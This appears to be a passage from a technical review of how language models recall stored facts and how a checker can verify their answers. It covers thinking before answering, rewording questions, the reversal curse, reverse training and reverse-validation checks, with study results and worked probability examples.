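Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested three models with and without thinking on two sets of 1,000 factual questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. With up to 100 attempts per question, thinking made every model more likely to give a right answer at least once, in some cases nearly twice as likely. Thinking didn't help noticeably more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones, but there were too few multi-step questions for a firm comparison.

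One possible reason is that thinking gives a model more computation before it answers. A model passes each token (a word or part of a word) through a fixed number of layers. Tokens before the answer add calculations whose results the model can use, even if the text is meaningless.

To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." and repeated it until it was as long as the original. The percentage of right answers on a single attempt rose on both sets of questions:

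| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary thinking | 27.9 | 56.9 |

The last row leaves out 25 SimpleQA-Verified questions and 39 EntityQuestions, so it isn't exactly comparable with the other rows. Even so, repeating one sentence evidently gave much of the benefit of thinking for a single answer.

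The researchers also included the sentence only once, because the model might simply work better in thinking mode, whatever the text. It did consistently worse than with the repeated sentence, so length mattered as well as mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of repetition grew until the input was about 2,000 tokens long and then declined. No amount of repetition fully matched ordinary thinking when the researchers took many attempts into account.

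One question was when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted the chemist Mary Engle Pennington. The model gave the wrong year, 2019, when it answered without thinking, and was also wrong with a single "Let me think." It gave the correct year, 2018, when that sentence was repeated. It also answered correctly after its ordinary thinking, which contained only a restatement of the question and a plan to search the web, which the model couldn't do. A single question about a year is weak evidence, because a guess could easily be right.

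#### Recalling related facts

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that recalling related facts during thinking can also make the answer easier to reach, an effect they call factual priming. To separate this from the effect of extra computation, they had another model list the facts in Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking and remove any that repeated the question or stated either the right answer or a wrong one that Gemini had settled on.

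They then turned thinking off and gave Gemini the remaining facts along with the question. It did considerably better than with meaningless text of about the same length. When they put the facts in place of its thinking instead, it did better still, and on EntityQuestions it matched ordinary thinking while using far less text. Gemini had produced all the facts itself, so the list added nothing that wasn't already in its output.

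For example, the researchers asked Gemini who the tenth king of Nepal was. With thinking turned off, it incorrectly named Jitari Malla. When it thought first, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave Gemini the rest of the list, with thinking turned off. It again answered correctly. When they gave it meaningless text instead of the list, it named the seventh king. A list of nine kings leads to the tenth, much as the opening of the Love and Money article leads to the bassist's name. By recalling the list, the model may have recreated a context similar to one in its training text.

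The filter kept statements that named the right person or company if they didn't link that name to the question. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model recognizing the answer in the list instead of recalling it. Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment without any statement that mentioned the answer. The benefit shrank, but the remaining facts still helped considerably more than meaningless text.

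#### False facts along the way

A model can also recall related facts incorrectly. Gekhman and colleagues had another copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with access to web search, check the facts in each reasoning trace. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4 per cent of final answers were right when all the facts were correct, compared with 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent.

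Much of this difference could come from differences between the questions, because a model with little knowledge of a subject is likely to get both the related facts and the answer wrong. The researchers therefore plotted, for each question, the accuracy of attempts with a false fact against the accuracy of attempts without one. If false facts made no difference, the points should lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, which the researchers take as evidence that false facts make a wrong answer more likely.

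The slopes are weaker evidence than they seem. Some of the accuracy figures came from as few as ten attempts, and random error in the figures on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even when there is no real difference. The average difference in accuracy within each question would be a better measure. Even a clear difference wouldn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because an attempt that has already gone wrong may produce both.

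Attempts that recalled only correct facts were more accurate than average. Choosing only these would raise expected accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9 to 59.8 per cent on EntityQuestions. But the researchers identified these attempts by searching the web, and a system with web access could look up the answer directly. Choosing attempts that stated any facts, true or false, needs no search and gave expected accuracies of 30.2 and 58.4 per cent.

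Gekhman and colleagues suggest rewarding models during training for thinking that contains correct facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026) also propose training for recall in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*. They compared four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step, and concluded that by default the models don't reason as well as they could about factual questions. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, improved access to stored facts. Ma and Hewitt argue that the best thinking for recall is whatever helps the model retrieve the fact, even if it isn't a logical argument or doesn't make sense to a reader.

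## Rewording the question

Thinking changes the text between a question and its answer, but someone checking a fact can also change the question itself. Suppose the question is which bassist formed Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The checker could reword it, put the opening of the Wikipedia article before it, or ask something else that depends on the same fact, such as whether the bassist's surname is longer than the drummer's. People call all of these "reformulating" the question, but they require the model to do different things.

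A paraphrase can also add information by accident. Rewording "Who played their first concert at the Boardwalk?" as "Which famous band played its first concert at the Boardwalk?" rules out solo singers and obscure groups. *Dissecting Paraphrases* (2024) proposes a test that varies a sentence's structure separately from added information about the type of thing it concerns.

### Changing only the words

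Around 2020, wording seemed to matter a lot. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tested BERT, an early language model that fills in a blank in a sentence. Earlier researchers had written one sentence for each of 41 kinds of fact, such as "x plays in y position". Jiang, Xu and colleagues found alternatives in Wikipedia and produced others by translating sentences into German and back. Changing "plays in" to "plays at" raised accuracy by 23 percentage points.

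With the original sentences, the smaller of two BERT models was right for 31.1 per cent of the facts. Using the best single alternative for each kind of fact raised this to 34.1 per cent, and using a weighted combination of sentences raised it to 39.6 per cent. At least one of the combined sentences produced the right answer for 52.6 per cent of the facts, so the combination often missed a right answer that one of its sentences had produced.

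Some of this gain may not come from better recall, because some kinds of fact have one very common answer. For example, more than half of the native-language questions have the answer "French", so a sentence can score well just by making that word more likely. When every distinct answer counted equally, the same combination raised accuracy only from 22.8 to 26.6 per cent.

Rewording a question can correct a model's mistake without raising the probability of the right answer. BERT completed "DirectX is developed by" with Intel, giving it a probability of about 35 per cent and the right answer, Microsoft, 11 per cent. When "created" replaced "developed", Microsoft became the top answer because Intel fell to 10 per cent, while Microsoft stayed at 11.

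Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, compared models' answers to different wordings of the same fact. They wrote and collected 328 sentences for 38 kinds of fact, and let each model choose only among plausible answers. The larger BERT model gave the same answer to two wordings 61.1 per cent of the time. It correctly answered 48.1 per cent of the facts with the standard wording, 65.7 per cent with at least one wording and 29.5 per cent with every wording.

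#### The test on newer models

Calderon and colleagues found no such sensitivity in their 13 models. They wrote each question in two ways, one close to the Wikipedia text and one conversational. The conversational version in the Love and Money example mentions "the three guys from Friends Again". They compared the share of facts each model passed under the two wordings, for direct and reverse questions and the multiple-choice versions of both, with thinking on and off. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of the 104 (4 question types × 13 models × 2 thinking settings) showed a significant difference.

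The correction makes small differences hard to detect. Among 104 tests, a few would look significant by chance, so each test needs stronger evidence. For one test to pass on its own, chance would have to produce a difference at least as large less than about once in 10,000 times. If the tests treated the two sets of answers as separate samples, a model that passed about 70 per cent of the questions would have needed a difference of 5 or 6 percentage points. A difference of a point or two could have gone undetected even if every model had it. The result does rule out an average difference over all the questions close to the 23 points that BERT gained from a single word.

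Equal averages can also hide changes in individual facts. Suppose a model passes 1,500 of the 2,150 questions in each wording:

| | Passes conversational wording | Fails conversational wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes wording close to the source** | 1,300 | 200 |
| **Fails wording close to the source** | 200 | 450 |

The two success rates are identical, yet 400 facts get a right answer under only one wording, and asking both ways would produce the right answer to 200 more questions than asking once. Calderon and colleagues compared only the rates, so their result doesn't show how often rewording changes whether an answer is right. To find out, researchers would have to count the facts whose result changes between wordings, then repeat one wording unchanged and subtract the number that change by chance.

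Both the models and the questions differ from those in the early studies. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both versions of each question, and the researchers removed questions that were vague or had several possible answers. BERT had to complete fragments, some of them odd, such as "x who converted to y". Part of the sensitivity to wording in the early studies may therefore have come from sentences that didn't make clear what belonged in the blank.

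#### The wording of the candidate

A checker that judges candidate answers by their probability is also sensitive to their wording. In an example from *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), replacing "devoted" with "dedicated" in a correct answer raised its probability from 0.04 to 0.94. A checker with a threshold of 0.5 would reject the first version and accept the second. The paper's remedy is to generate several paraphrases of each candidate and add up their probabilities. Wording matters less for a name like Oasis, which has few alternatives, than for an answer that is a phrase.

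### Adding context

During training, the model learned to predict "Bobby Paterson" in the Love and Money article from the article's whole opening, which mentions Glasgow and 1985 and names the other members. A short question contains only part of that text, so it may not make his name the most likely answer.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, show how much a model's recall of a fact can depend on the fact's context in training. They trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six facts, such as birth date, university and employer. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models got 9.7 per cent of the test questions right when each person had a single biography, with the facts always in the same order, and over 96 per cent when each person had five biographies in different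 wordings, with the sentences shuffled.

Allen-Zhu and Li examined the models' internal activity and concluded that varied biographies tie each fact more closely to the person's name. With only one biography, a model can presumably use the preceding sentences as well as the name to predict the employer, so a question that supplies only the name lacks much of the cue. This may be why rare facts are harder to recall than popular ones, since a rare fact is likely to appear in fewer different texts.

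In their encoding tests, Calderon and colleagues included this context, usually about 100 words from the opening of the article. With it, GPT-5 could answer questions that it sometimes missed when they were asked alone.

The opening may also let a model infer the answer from details such as Glasgow and 1985. A researcher could test this by comparing the original opening with one that gives the same details in different words and order. If both helped equally, the details would matter more than the opening's resemblance to the source.

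A closed-book checker has no article to copy details from, so it can only prompt the model to first write down what it recalls about the subject, as in the experiments on thinking, or add details it already has, such as the names of the band's other members. Those details must be right, because a wrong year or city may lead the model to recall a different band.

### Asking for something that follows from the fact

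A claim often follows from stored facts. To check whether one politician is older than another, a model has to recall two birth dates and compare them. Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether models can do this without writing the dates down.

They started with models trained on the varied biographies, which could state nearly everyone's birth date and field of study. They then trained these models on yes/no questions about some of the people and tested them on questions about the others. The questions asked whether a person was born in an even month, whether one person's birth month came later in the year than another's, or whether one person had studied a "luckier" subject than another. The researchers had given each of 100 subjects an arbitrary luck score. The models either answered directly or first wrote down the facts they needed, such as "October".

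The table gives the percentage of right answers after training on questions about 10,000 and 50,000 people.

| Question | Guessing | Direct (10,000) | Facts first (10,000) | Direct (50,000) | Facts first (50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even month? | 50.0 | 75.9 | 94.2 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Later month? | 54.2 | 65.4 | 87.7 | 85.6 | 99.0 |
| Luckier subject? | 50.5 | 52.5 | 88.8 | 53.9 | 99.6 |

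To answer the first question, a model that can recall the month only has to learn which six of the twelve months are even. After 10,000 examples, its score was still only about halfway between guessing and perfect, although it could state almost every birth date. Accuracy at comparing subjects directly stayed close to guessing even after 2.5 million examples.

Practice in stating the facts hardly changed these results. Training that mixed direct answers with answers that began with the facts also made little difference, unless the model could write the facts down during the test too. The models had little difficulty when only the format changed, such as when they had to give the month as a number from 1 to 12. This fits the result of Calderon and colleagues, since a model can cope with new wording and still fail when it has to use the fact.

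Part of a fact can be hard to recall on its own. Some models could give a full birth date such as "October 2, 1996" but not the year alone. In their training data, the year always came after the month and day, so the models may have relied on those as context for the year.

Allen-Zhu and Li also asked the 2023 version of GPT-4 to compare celebrities' birth dates. They chose people whose birth dates it could state 99 per cent of the time. When it answered without writing the dates down, it was right 71.1 per cent of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, but only 52.3 per cent for those born between 1900 and 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the training data contained less about the older group. But birth dates within one decade are also closer together, so a rough memory of when someone lived is less useful. In May 2024, GPT-4 and Llama 3 still made such mistakes in examples the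 researchers tried. Models that think before answering can write the dates down without being told to, so the problem mainly affects answers given without thinking first.

These results show that a yes/no question can be harder than recall, even though guessing succeeds half the time, but not that every yes/no question is. "Was Anya born in October?" names the month, which may help the model recognise the fact in a way that "Was Anya born in an even month?" doesn't. Allen-Zhu and Li didn't test questions that name the answer, but Davidson and colleagues did, with their invented cures, and found that models could judge such claims before they could recall the answers. When a claim has to be inferred from stored facts, it is safer to have the model state those facts before comparing them.

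### Indirect questions

A model can say yes when asked whether a book exists, even if it has stored nothing about the book. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) instead asked models who wrote the book, which they call an indirect query. The idea comes from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask open questions, because people who haven't seen the same thing are unlikely to describe it the same way.

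Each model suggested 1,000 titles on topics in computer science, and a title counted as real if a web search found it. By this test, 46.8 per cent of GPT-4's titles were invented. Each model then checked its own titles in two ways. In the direct check, it answered whether the reference existed, ten times for each of three wordings of the question. In the indirect check, it named the reference's authors in three separate sessions and then judged how far the lists overlapped. Similar lists counted as evidence that the title was real.

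For GPT-4, the indirect check and the best direct check were about equally good at separating real titles from invented ones, with AUROCs of 0.878 and 0.887 respectively. The indirect check did better for ChatGPT and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Averaging the direct and indirect scores worked best for every model, which suggests that the two checks don't always fail on the same titles. Neither check worked well for the smaller Llama 2 models.

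Asking for the authors can also make the checker reject a real book. A model may recognise the title but have no authors stored for it, and so give different names each time. For someone compiling a reading list, losing a real book may matter less than including an invented one.

### One claim in three versions

The same approach can test an ordinary claim that the checker doesn't know to be true or false, such as "Bobby Paterson was the bassist who formed Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again."

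| Version | Question | Answer that supports the claim | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Was Bobby Paterson the bassist who formed Love and Money with them? | Yes | Agreement bias, or a vague link between his name and the band |
| Open | Who was the bassist who formed Love and Money with them? | Bobby Paterson | A mistake the model has learned |
| Indirect | Who were the original members of Love and Money, and what did each play? | The same line-up in several sessions, with Paterson on bass | A learned mistake, or a line-up that merely sounds likely |

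A single "yes" is weak evidence because a model may accept more than one answer, as Davidson and colleagues' models did with the old and new answers after an update. The checker can repeat the question with another name, such as Neil Cunningham, a wrong option in Calderon and colleagues' multiple-choice question. If the model accepts that name too, its first "yes" is little evidence that the first name was correct.

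If the model answers "Bobby Paterson" to the open question, the evidence is stronger, because the question doesn't mention him and a guess would rarely produce his name. If it says it doesn't know, the checker learns almost nothing about the claim, since the model may have stored the fact but be unable to recall it from this question. If it names Cunningham after accepting Paterson, at least one of its answers is wrong, but the checker can't tell which from the conflict alone.

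The indirect question calls for more information than the claim contains. If the bassist changes from one session to the next while the other members stay the same, the model has probably stored part of the line-up and is guessing the rest. If the whole line-up stays the same but the bassist is not the one named in the claim, that is evidence against the claim.

### When the answers agree

Agreement between versions is weaker evidence than it seems, because the answers come from the same weights and a single false belief can affect them all. If the mistakes were independent, they would match only by coincidence.

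Suppose half the claims are false, and the answers to each version of a question support 80 per cent of the true claims and 30 per cent of the false ones. One supporting answer raises the probability that a claim is true from 50 to 73 per cent. Supporting answers to three versions would raise it to 95 per cent if errors on different versions were independent.

Now suppose that the model has learned 75 per cent of the true claims and, by mistake, 20 per cent of the false ones, and supports all of these in every version. It guesses about the others, just often enough that each version still has the same success rate as before. Three supporting answers now raise the probability to only 79 per cent. Further versions hardly change this, because they remove lucky guesses but not learned mistakes. With enough versions, the odds that a claim is true approach

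true claims learned / false claims learned = 0.75/0.20 = 3.75 to 1,

which is also 79 per cent.

Elazar and colleagues measured how often a model repeats a mistake. For facts that the larger BERT model never got right in any wording, two wordings still gave the same answer 48.1 per cent of the time. The rate was 65.2 per cent for facts that it got right at least once. The model never got about a third of the facts right, so these rates imply that more than a quarter of the matching pairs shared a false answer. This is a rough estimate based on averages over the kinds of fact, and the short lists of possible answers made chance matches more likely. A program with no knowledge of individual facts, which always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact, was perfectly consistent and was right 23.1 per cent of the time.

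Conflicting answers are more useful as a warning, but a checker that rejects every answer that changes with the wording will also reject some right ones. The larger BERT model got 48.1 per cent of the facts right with the standard wording, but only 29.5 per cent right with every wording, so this rule would have discarded nearly two-fifths of its right answers.

Indirect questions can fail for the same reason as paraphrases. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three sessions it named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. Agrawal and colleagues suggest also asking for the year or the place of publication. But here the model might give the details of the real book, and its answers would agree again. Naming both titles and asking how the books differ would address the confusion more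 directly, though Agrawal and colleagues didn't try this.

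## Asking the question in the other direction

A checker can also reverse the question. If a model has answered "Oasis" to the Boardwalk question, the checker can ask at which club Oasis played its first concert. Someone who knows the fact will usually find both questions easy, but a language model may answer one and fail the other every time, so it matters which question is used to get the answer and which is used to check it.

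### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on short sentences about invented celebrities. For 30 of them, the name always came before the description, as in a sentence saying that Daphne Barrington directed the film *A Journey Through Time*. For another 30, the description came first. The model saw 30 paraphrases of each of these facts, all in the same order. Other facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed. The researchers then asked about each fact in both directions, in new wordings. The table shows the percentage of exact answers from the largest GPT-3 model.

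| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50.0 is lower than the 96.7 partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

Berglund and colleagues gave descriptions to twelve fine-tuned models of four sizes. In every model, the right name was no more probable than a random name from the training sentences. So neither more attempts nor a checker that accepts names above some probability would have helped. More training data and a question-and-answer format made no difference.

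The researchers also tested real facts by asking GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It was right 79 per cent of the time, which gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then asked for the child in each pair, giving GPT-4 ten attempts and counting one right answer as a success. It succeeded for only 33 per cent of the pairs. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son.

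This test is less direct, because the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 may also have learned in training to avoid questions about private individuals. But the Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

### Why training can store one direction only

Suppose a training text says that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Training on it makes her name more probable after his, but never requires the model to predict "Tom Cruise" from text that already contains "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that if A always comes before B, next-word training raises p(B | A), the probability of B given A, but doesn't ensure a good estimate of p(A | B).

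They tested this with GLM, a model that can learn either by predicting the next word or by filling in a blank with text on both sides of it. They fine-tuned it on sentences that gave each invented celebrity's name before the description. After next-word training, neither of the two sizes of GLM named any of the celebrities from a description. After training to fill in blanks, the smaller model named 88 per cent of them and the larger 74 per cent. Both methods used the same data, so the training method must account for much of the curse.

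*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) summarises a mathematical result for a simplified one-layer model. Training on "A is B" strengthens the weight from A to B but not the separate weight from B to A. The probability of the forward answer approaches one, while the probability of the reverse answer never rises above chance.

In principle, a model could work out the reverse answer from forward memories alone. By Bayes' rule,

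p(A | B) = p(B | A) p(A) / Σ p(B | A′) p(A′),

where the sum runs over every possible name A′. To name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son this way, the model would have to go through the people it knows, recall each one's mother and see whose matches. That is a long search, much like trying prime numbers to find the factors of 8,051. But if someone proposes Tom Cruise, the model only has to recall his mother and compare. Checking a fact stored in one direction can therefore be much easier than finding the answer, as long as the model's forward memory is right.

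#### What reverse training changes

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed, except within names. When a sentence about Cruise's birth is reversed, his mother's name comes first and his comes last, so the model has to predict "Cruise" from "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". In another version of the method, the researchers cut the text into random segments of up to 25 tokens and reversed the order of the segments.

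With ordinary fine-tuning, a model with 7 billion parameters named none of the invented celebrities from their descriptions when the names had come first in training. Adding backward text with names kept intact raised accuracy to 89.7 per cent, and keeping random segments intact raised it to 99.0 per cent. Where the description had come first, the model had to produce a whole description from a name. Keeping names intact raised accuracy on this task only from 4.0 to 6.0 per cent, but keeping random segments intact raised it to 70.0 per cent. The backward text evidently has to preserve the phrase that the model will later need to produce.

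The gains were smaller for real people. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters and asked them to name celebrities when given their parents' names. The best backward method produced the right name within ten attempts in 10.4 per cent of cases, compared with 3.9 per cent for a standard model that had used the same amount of computing.

They also repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's test of whether a model can name a person from the details in an invented biography. Reverse training that kept names intact raised accuracy from 0 to 99 per cent when the question gave all six details, but accuracy stayed at 0 when it gave only the birth date. In the reversed biographies, the name came after all the details, so the model had learned to associate it with the whole set. Even after reverse training, a model may therefore need several details to name the person.

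Other changes to the training data can help. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that their data recipe raised a 1-billion-parameter model's success rate on reversal tasks from almost zero to 50 per cent.

### Recognising an answer the model can't recall

If a model can check names by recalling forwards from each one, it should do much better on a reverse question when the question lists the names. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* by fine-tuning six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on the invented celebrities. They asked open questions and multiple-choice questions with four options. The wrong options belonged to other invented celebrities from the same training group, so the right option wasn't the only familiar one. The table gives the range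 of scores across the six models in per cent. Guessing would score 25 on the multiple-choice questions.

| Order in training | Question asks for | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | Description | 91.5–97.4 | 65.3–74.7 |
| Name, then description | Name | 0.3–3.9 | 64.8–78.3 |
| Description, then name | Description | 4.9–11.1 | 24.2–28.2 |
| Description, then name | Name | 84.6–94.2 | 22.3–31.4 |

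The second row shows clear recognition without recall. The models almost never produced the name from the description, but they usually picked it out of four options.

In the last row, the models could name the person when asked openly, yet did little better than guessing when the name was one of four options. Lin and colleagues suggest that models start from the names in a multiple-choice question and try to recall a description for each, which works only if the name came before the description in training. When they told four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing a name, the fact began with a name 71 to 97 per cent of the time. In one example, the model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, but it wrote that Xavier Pendleton, one of the wrong options, had composed it, and then chose him.

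This result also counts against the simpler explanation that the models picked whichever name had appeared with the description. Name and description appeared together equally often in both training orders, so this method should have worked for both. When the models chose correctly, they seem to have relied on the forward link from name to description, not on a stored link from description to name. Scores for description-first facts stayed close to chance even when the models trained for 20 passes through the data instead of 3.

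#### Direct and reverse questions about real facts

Calderon and colleagues found a much smaller gap with real facts. With thinking turned off, GPT-5 passed 82.9 per cent of direct questions about facts it had encoded and 74 per cent of reverse questions. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. The gap may be smaller because many of these facts also appear in the opposite order in other texts, whereas the invented facts appeared in only one order.

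In multiple choice, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in one. But the experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests that a model could instead be answering the reverse question using only the direct link. With "Oasis" among the options, it can recall where Oasis first played and match that to the Boardwalk.

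#### Eliminating the wrong options

A model may not even need the link between Oasis and the Boardwalk. If it knows where Blur, Pulp and Suede first played, it can rule them out and choose the band that is left. Suppose it can rule out each wrong option with probability e, independently of the others, and guesses among the remaining options. If it knows nothing about the right one, its expected score is

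(1 + e + e² + e³)/4.

With e = 0.8, that is 74 per cent. Partial elimination helps less when more than half of eight answers must be right, as in Calderon and colleagues' test. If the guesses were independent, this model would still pass about 66 per cent of the questions.

Elimination might also explain why reverse questions were often easier. Their options are the entities that come first in the source texts, so the model can try forward recall from each one. A direct question about Oasis lists clubs as options, so the model can only recall forward from the band. If that fails, it would have to rule out clubs by remembering which bands started at each, which is the harder direction.

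A model could eliminate Calderon and colleagues' wrong options even though they resemble the right answer, because it may know the history of every band on the list. Elimination could also have helped in Lin and colleagues' test, since the models had learned a description for every name on the list. To measure the effect of elimination, researchers could replace the right answer with a name the model has never seen. A model that works by elimination would choose the new name nearly as often as it had chosen the right answer.

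#### Thinking first

Thinking reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2. It raised the pass rate by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones. This may be because the model can write down several candidates while thinking and recall forwards from each, which turns an open question into something like a multiple-choice one. Calderon and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

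Some reverse questions also become forward ones if the model starts further back. Golovneva and colleagues asked GPT-4 which line of the American national anthem comes before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave". It gave the wrong line, although it answered correctly when they asked which line comes next. A model could find the earlier line by reciting the verse from the beginning. Repeated text may help in a similar way, since *RECALL* (2025) reports that recurring patterns in training data can lead a model from a later passage back to an earlier one.

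### One stored fact or two?

Someone who learns that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk seems to learn one fact that they can recall given either the band or the venue. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) links the reversal curse to a broader difficulty models have in binding what they learn about one thing into a single concept. If that is the cause, a model that overcomes the curse might do so by storing both directions of a fact together.

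Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked for such a shared record. They trained models on many facts in both directions and on others in one direction only. Models trained to predict the next word again gave almost no right answers when asked about the one-direction facts in reverse. Models trained with either of two methods that hide parts of a sentence and have the model restore them did better. On the invented celebrities, for example, models trained with one method gave the right name 86.4 per cent of the time, and those trained with the other 45.0 per cent.

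These methods worked only if the model sometimes had to predict the entity that came first. When the researchers never hid that entity, accuracy fell to zero on all three sets of facts where they could run the test. So the gain came from practice predicting that entity, not simply from having text on both sides of a gap.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity for 20 facts and their reverses, and found that a fact and its reverse were far apart. They also trained a simple classifier to use differences in activity to distinguish a fact and its reverse from two separate facts. With one training method, it couldn't tell reverses from unrelated facts, while with the other it mainly confused reverses with different facts about the same entity. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries.

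The evidence is limited to small models and newly taught facts, and the classifier could detect only linear patterns, so it could have missed a more complicated link between the entries. The evidence doesn't establish how GPT-5 stores facts about Oasis, but it weakens the inference that a model has stored a single fact because it answers correctly in both directions.

It also complicates the distinction between a fact that is missing and one that is stored but not retrieved. A model may have stored a link from Oasis to the Boardwalk but none from the Boardwalk to Oasis. Rewording the reverse question then can't help, because there is no reverse link to retrieve, but proposing the right name can, because it lets the model use the link it has.

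### When a reverse check is informative

Suppose a checker asks a question in the other direction and compares the answer with the claim. Let m be the probability of a match if the claim is true, and f the probability of a match if it is false. A match multiplies the odds that the claim is true by m/f. A mismatch, including "I don't know", multiplies them by

(1 − m)/(1 − f).

For an open question, f is usually small, because the model's answer rarely matches a wrong claim by chance. A mismatch then counts against the claim only if m is high, meaning the model can usually recall the fact in the direction of the check.

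The rates from the celebrity test give a rough idea of the difference. The table assumes that f is 0.01 and that the claim is as likely to be true as false before the check.

| The check asks for | m | Probability of truth after a match | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The celebrity's mother | 0.79 | 98.8% | 17.5% |
| The mother's famous child | 0.33 | 97.1% | 40.4% |

A match is strong evidence in both directions. But a mismatch is strong evidence only when the check asks for the mother.

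A reverse check is therefore most useful when the draft answer came from the hard direction and the check uses the easy one. If a model has named an actor as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, the checker can ask who that actor's mother is. The model has probably stored the mother's name, so a different answer suggests that the draft is wrong. The check doesn't identify the right son, but the checker can test other names the same way.

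In the opposite case, the model correctly names Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, and the check then asks for her son. The check will probably fail even though the claim is true. With the invented celebrities, m was zero or close to it, so a mismatch would have barely changed the odds that an answer was true. A checker that treated a mismatch as an error would have rejected nearly every true answer.

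Outside an experiment, nobody using a model can look up which part of a fact came first in the text it learned from. A reasonable guess is to start the question from the person or thing that texts are mainly about. Articles about Tom Cruise mention his mother, but few articles start with her. The results of Lin and colleagues also favour starting from a name rather than a description, if the fact comes from a biography that begins with the name.

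The check also has to leave out the draft. Berglund and colleagues found that models can reverse a statement when it is in the prompt. A checker that can see the claim about Cruise's mother could therefore read her son's name from it, whether or not the claim is true. That would push f towards 1, and a match would be very little evidence that the claim is true.

#### Reverse checks in practice

In *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection*, Yang, Sun and Wan (2023) apply such a check to short encyclopedia articles written by ChatGPT. They remove the subject's name and ask ChatGPT who or what the remaining details describe. They classify the article as factual if ChatGPT names the original subject, and as containing an error if it doesn't.

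This check goes from description to name, which is often the harder direction. An accurate article about an obscure person may fail the check because the model can't produce the name. An inaccurate article is also likely to pass, since one about the band Love and Money with a single wrong date still contains enough to identify the band. In one version, Yang and colleagues also ask what percentage of the details fit and require more than 90, but this helps only if the model can detect which details are wrong.

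*InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024) has a model rebuild the question from its answer five times, then measures how similar the results are to the original question. The paper tests this reverse check on the casts of films, the authors and dates of books, and the capitals of countries. When the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model checked its own answers, the similarity separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.823 on films, 0.761 on books and 0.959 on capitals. A method that repeated the original question and compared the answers scored 0.820, 0.784 and 0.963, so the reverse check had no clear advantage. GPT-3 did slightly better with the reverse check, by 0.035 on films and 0.024 on books.

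These averages mix facts that are easier to recall forwards with facts that are easier to recall backwards. To test the rule about direction, researchers would have to sort the facts by how often the model recalls them each way and compare the value of a mismatch in each group.

### Relations with several right answers

A different answer to the reverse question contradicts the claim only if the question has one right answer. If a woman has two sons and the model's answer is the other son, both the claim and the answer can be true. GPT-5's 74 per cent on reverse questions comes from questions with a single answer, so it doesn't apply to ordinary questions about somebody's children or books.

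Many relations have a single answer in one direction only. A person has one birthplace, but a city is the birthplace of many people. A novel usually has one author, who may have written twenty novels. If a model names one of those twenty at random, its answer will differ from the novel in a true claim 95 per cent of the time. With f at 0.01, a mismatch would lower the probability that the claim is true from 50 to only 49 per cent. If the model always names the author's best-known novel, its answer will never match a true claim about any of the others.

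The checker can instead ask for all the author's novels and look for the title. A missing title is weak evidence against the claim that the author wrote it, unless the list is complete. A long list also makes a match less convincing, because each extra title is another chance for the model to include a novel the author didn't write.

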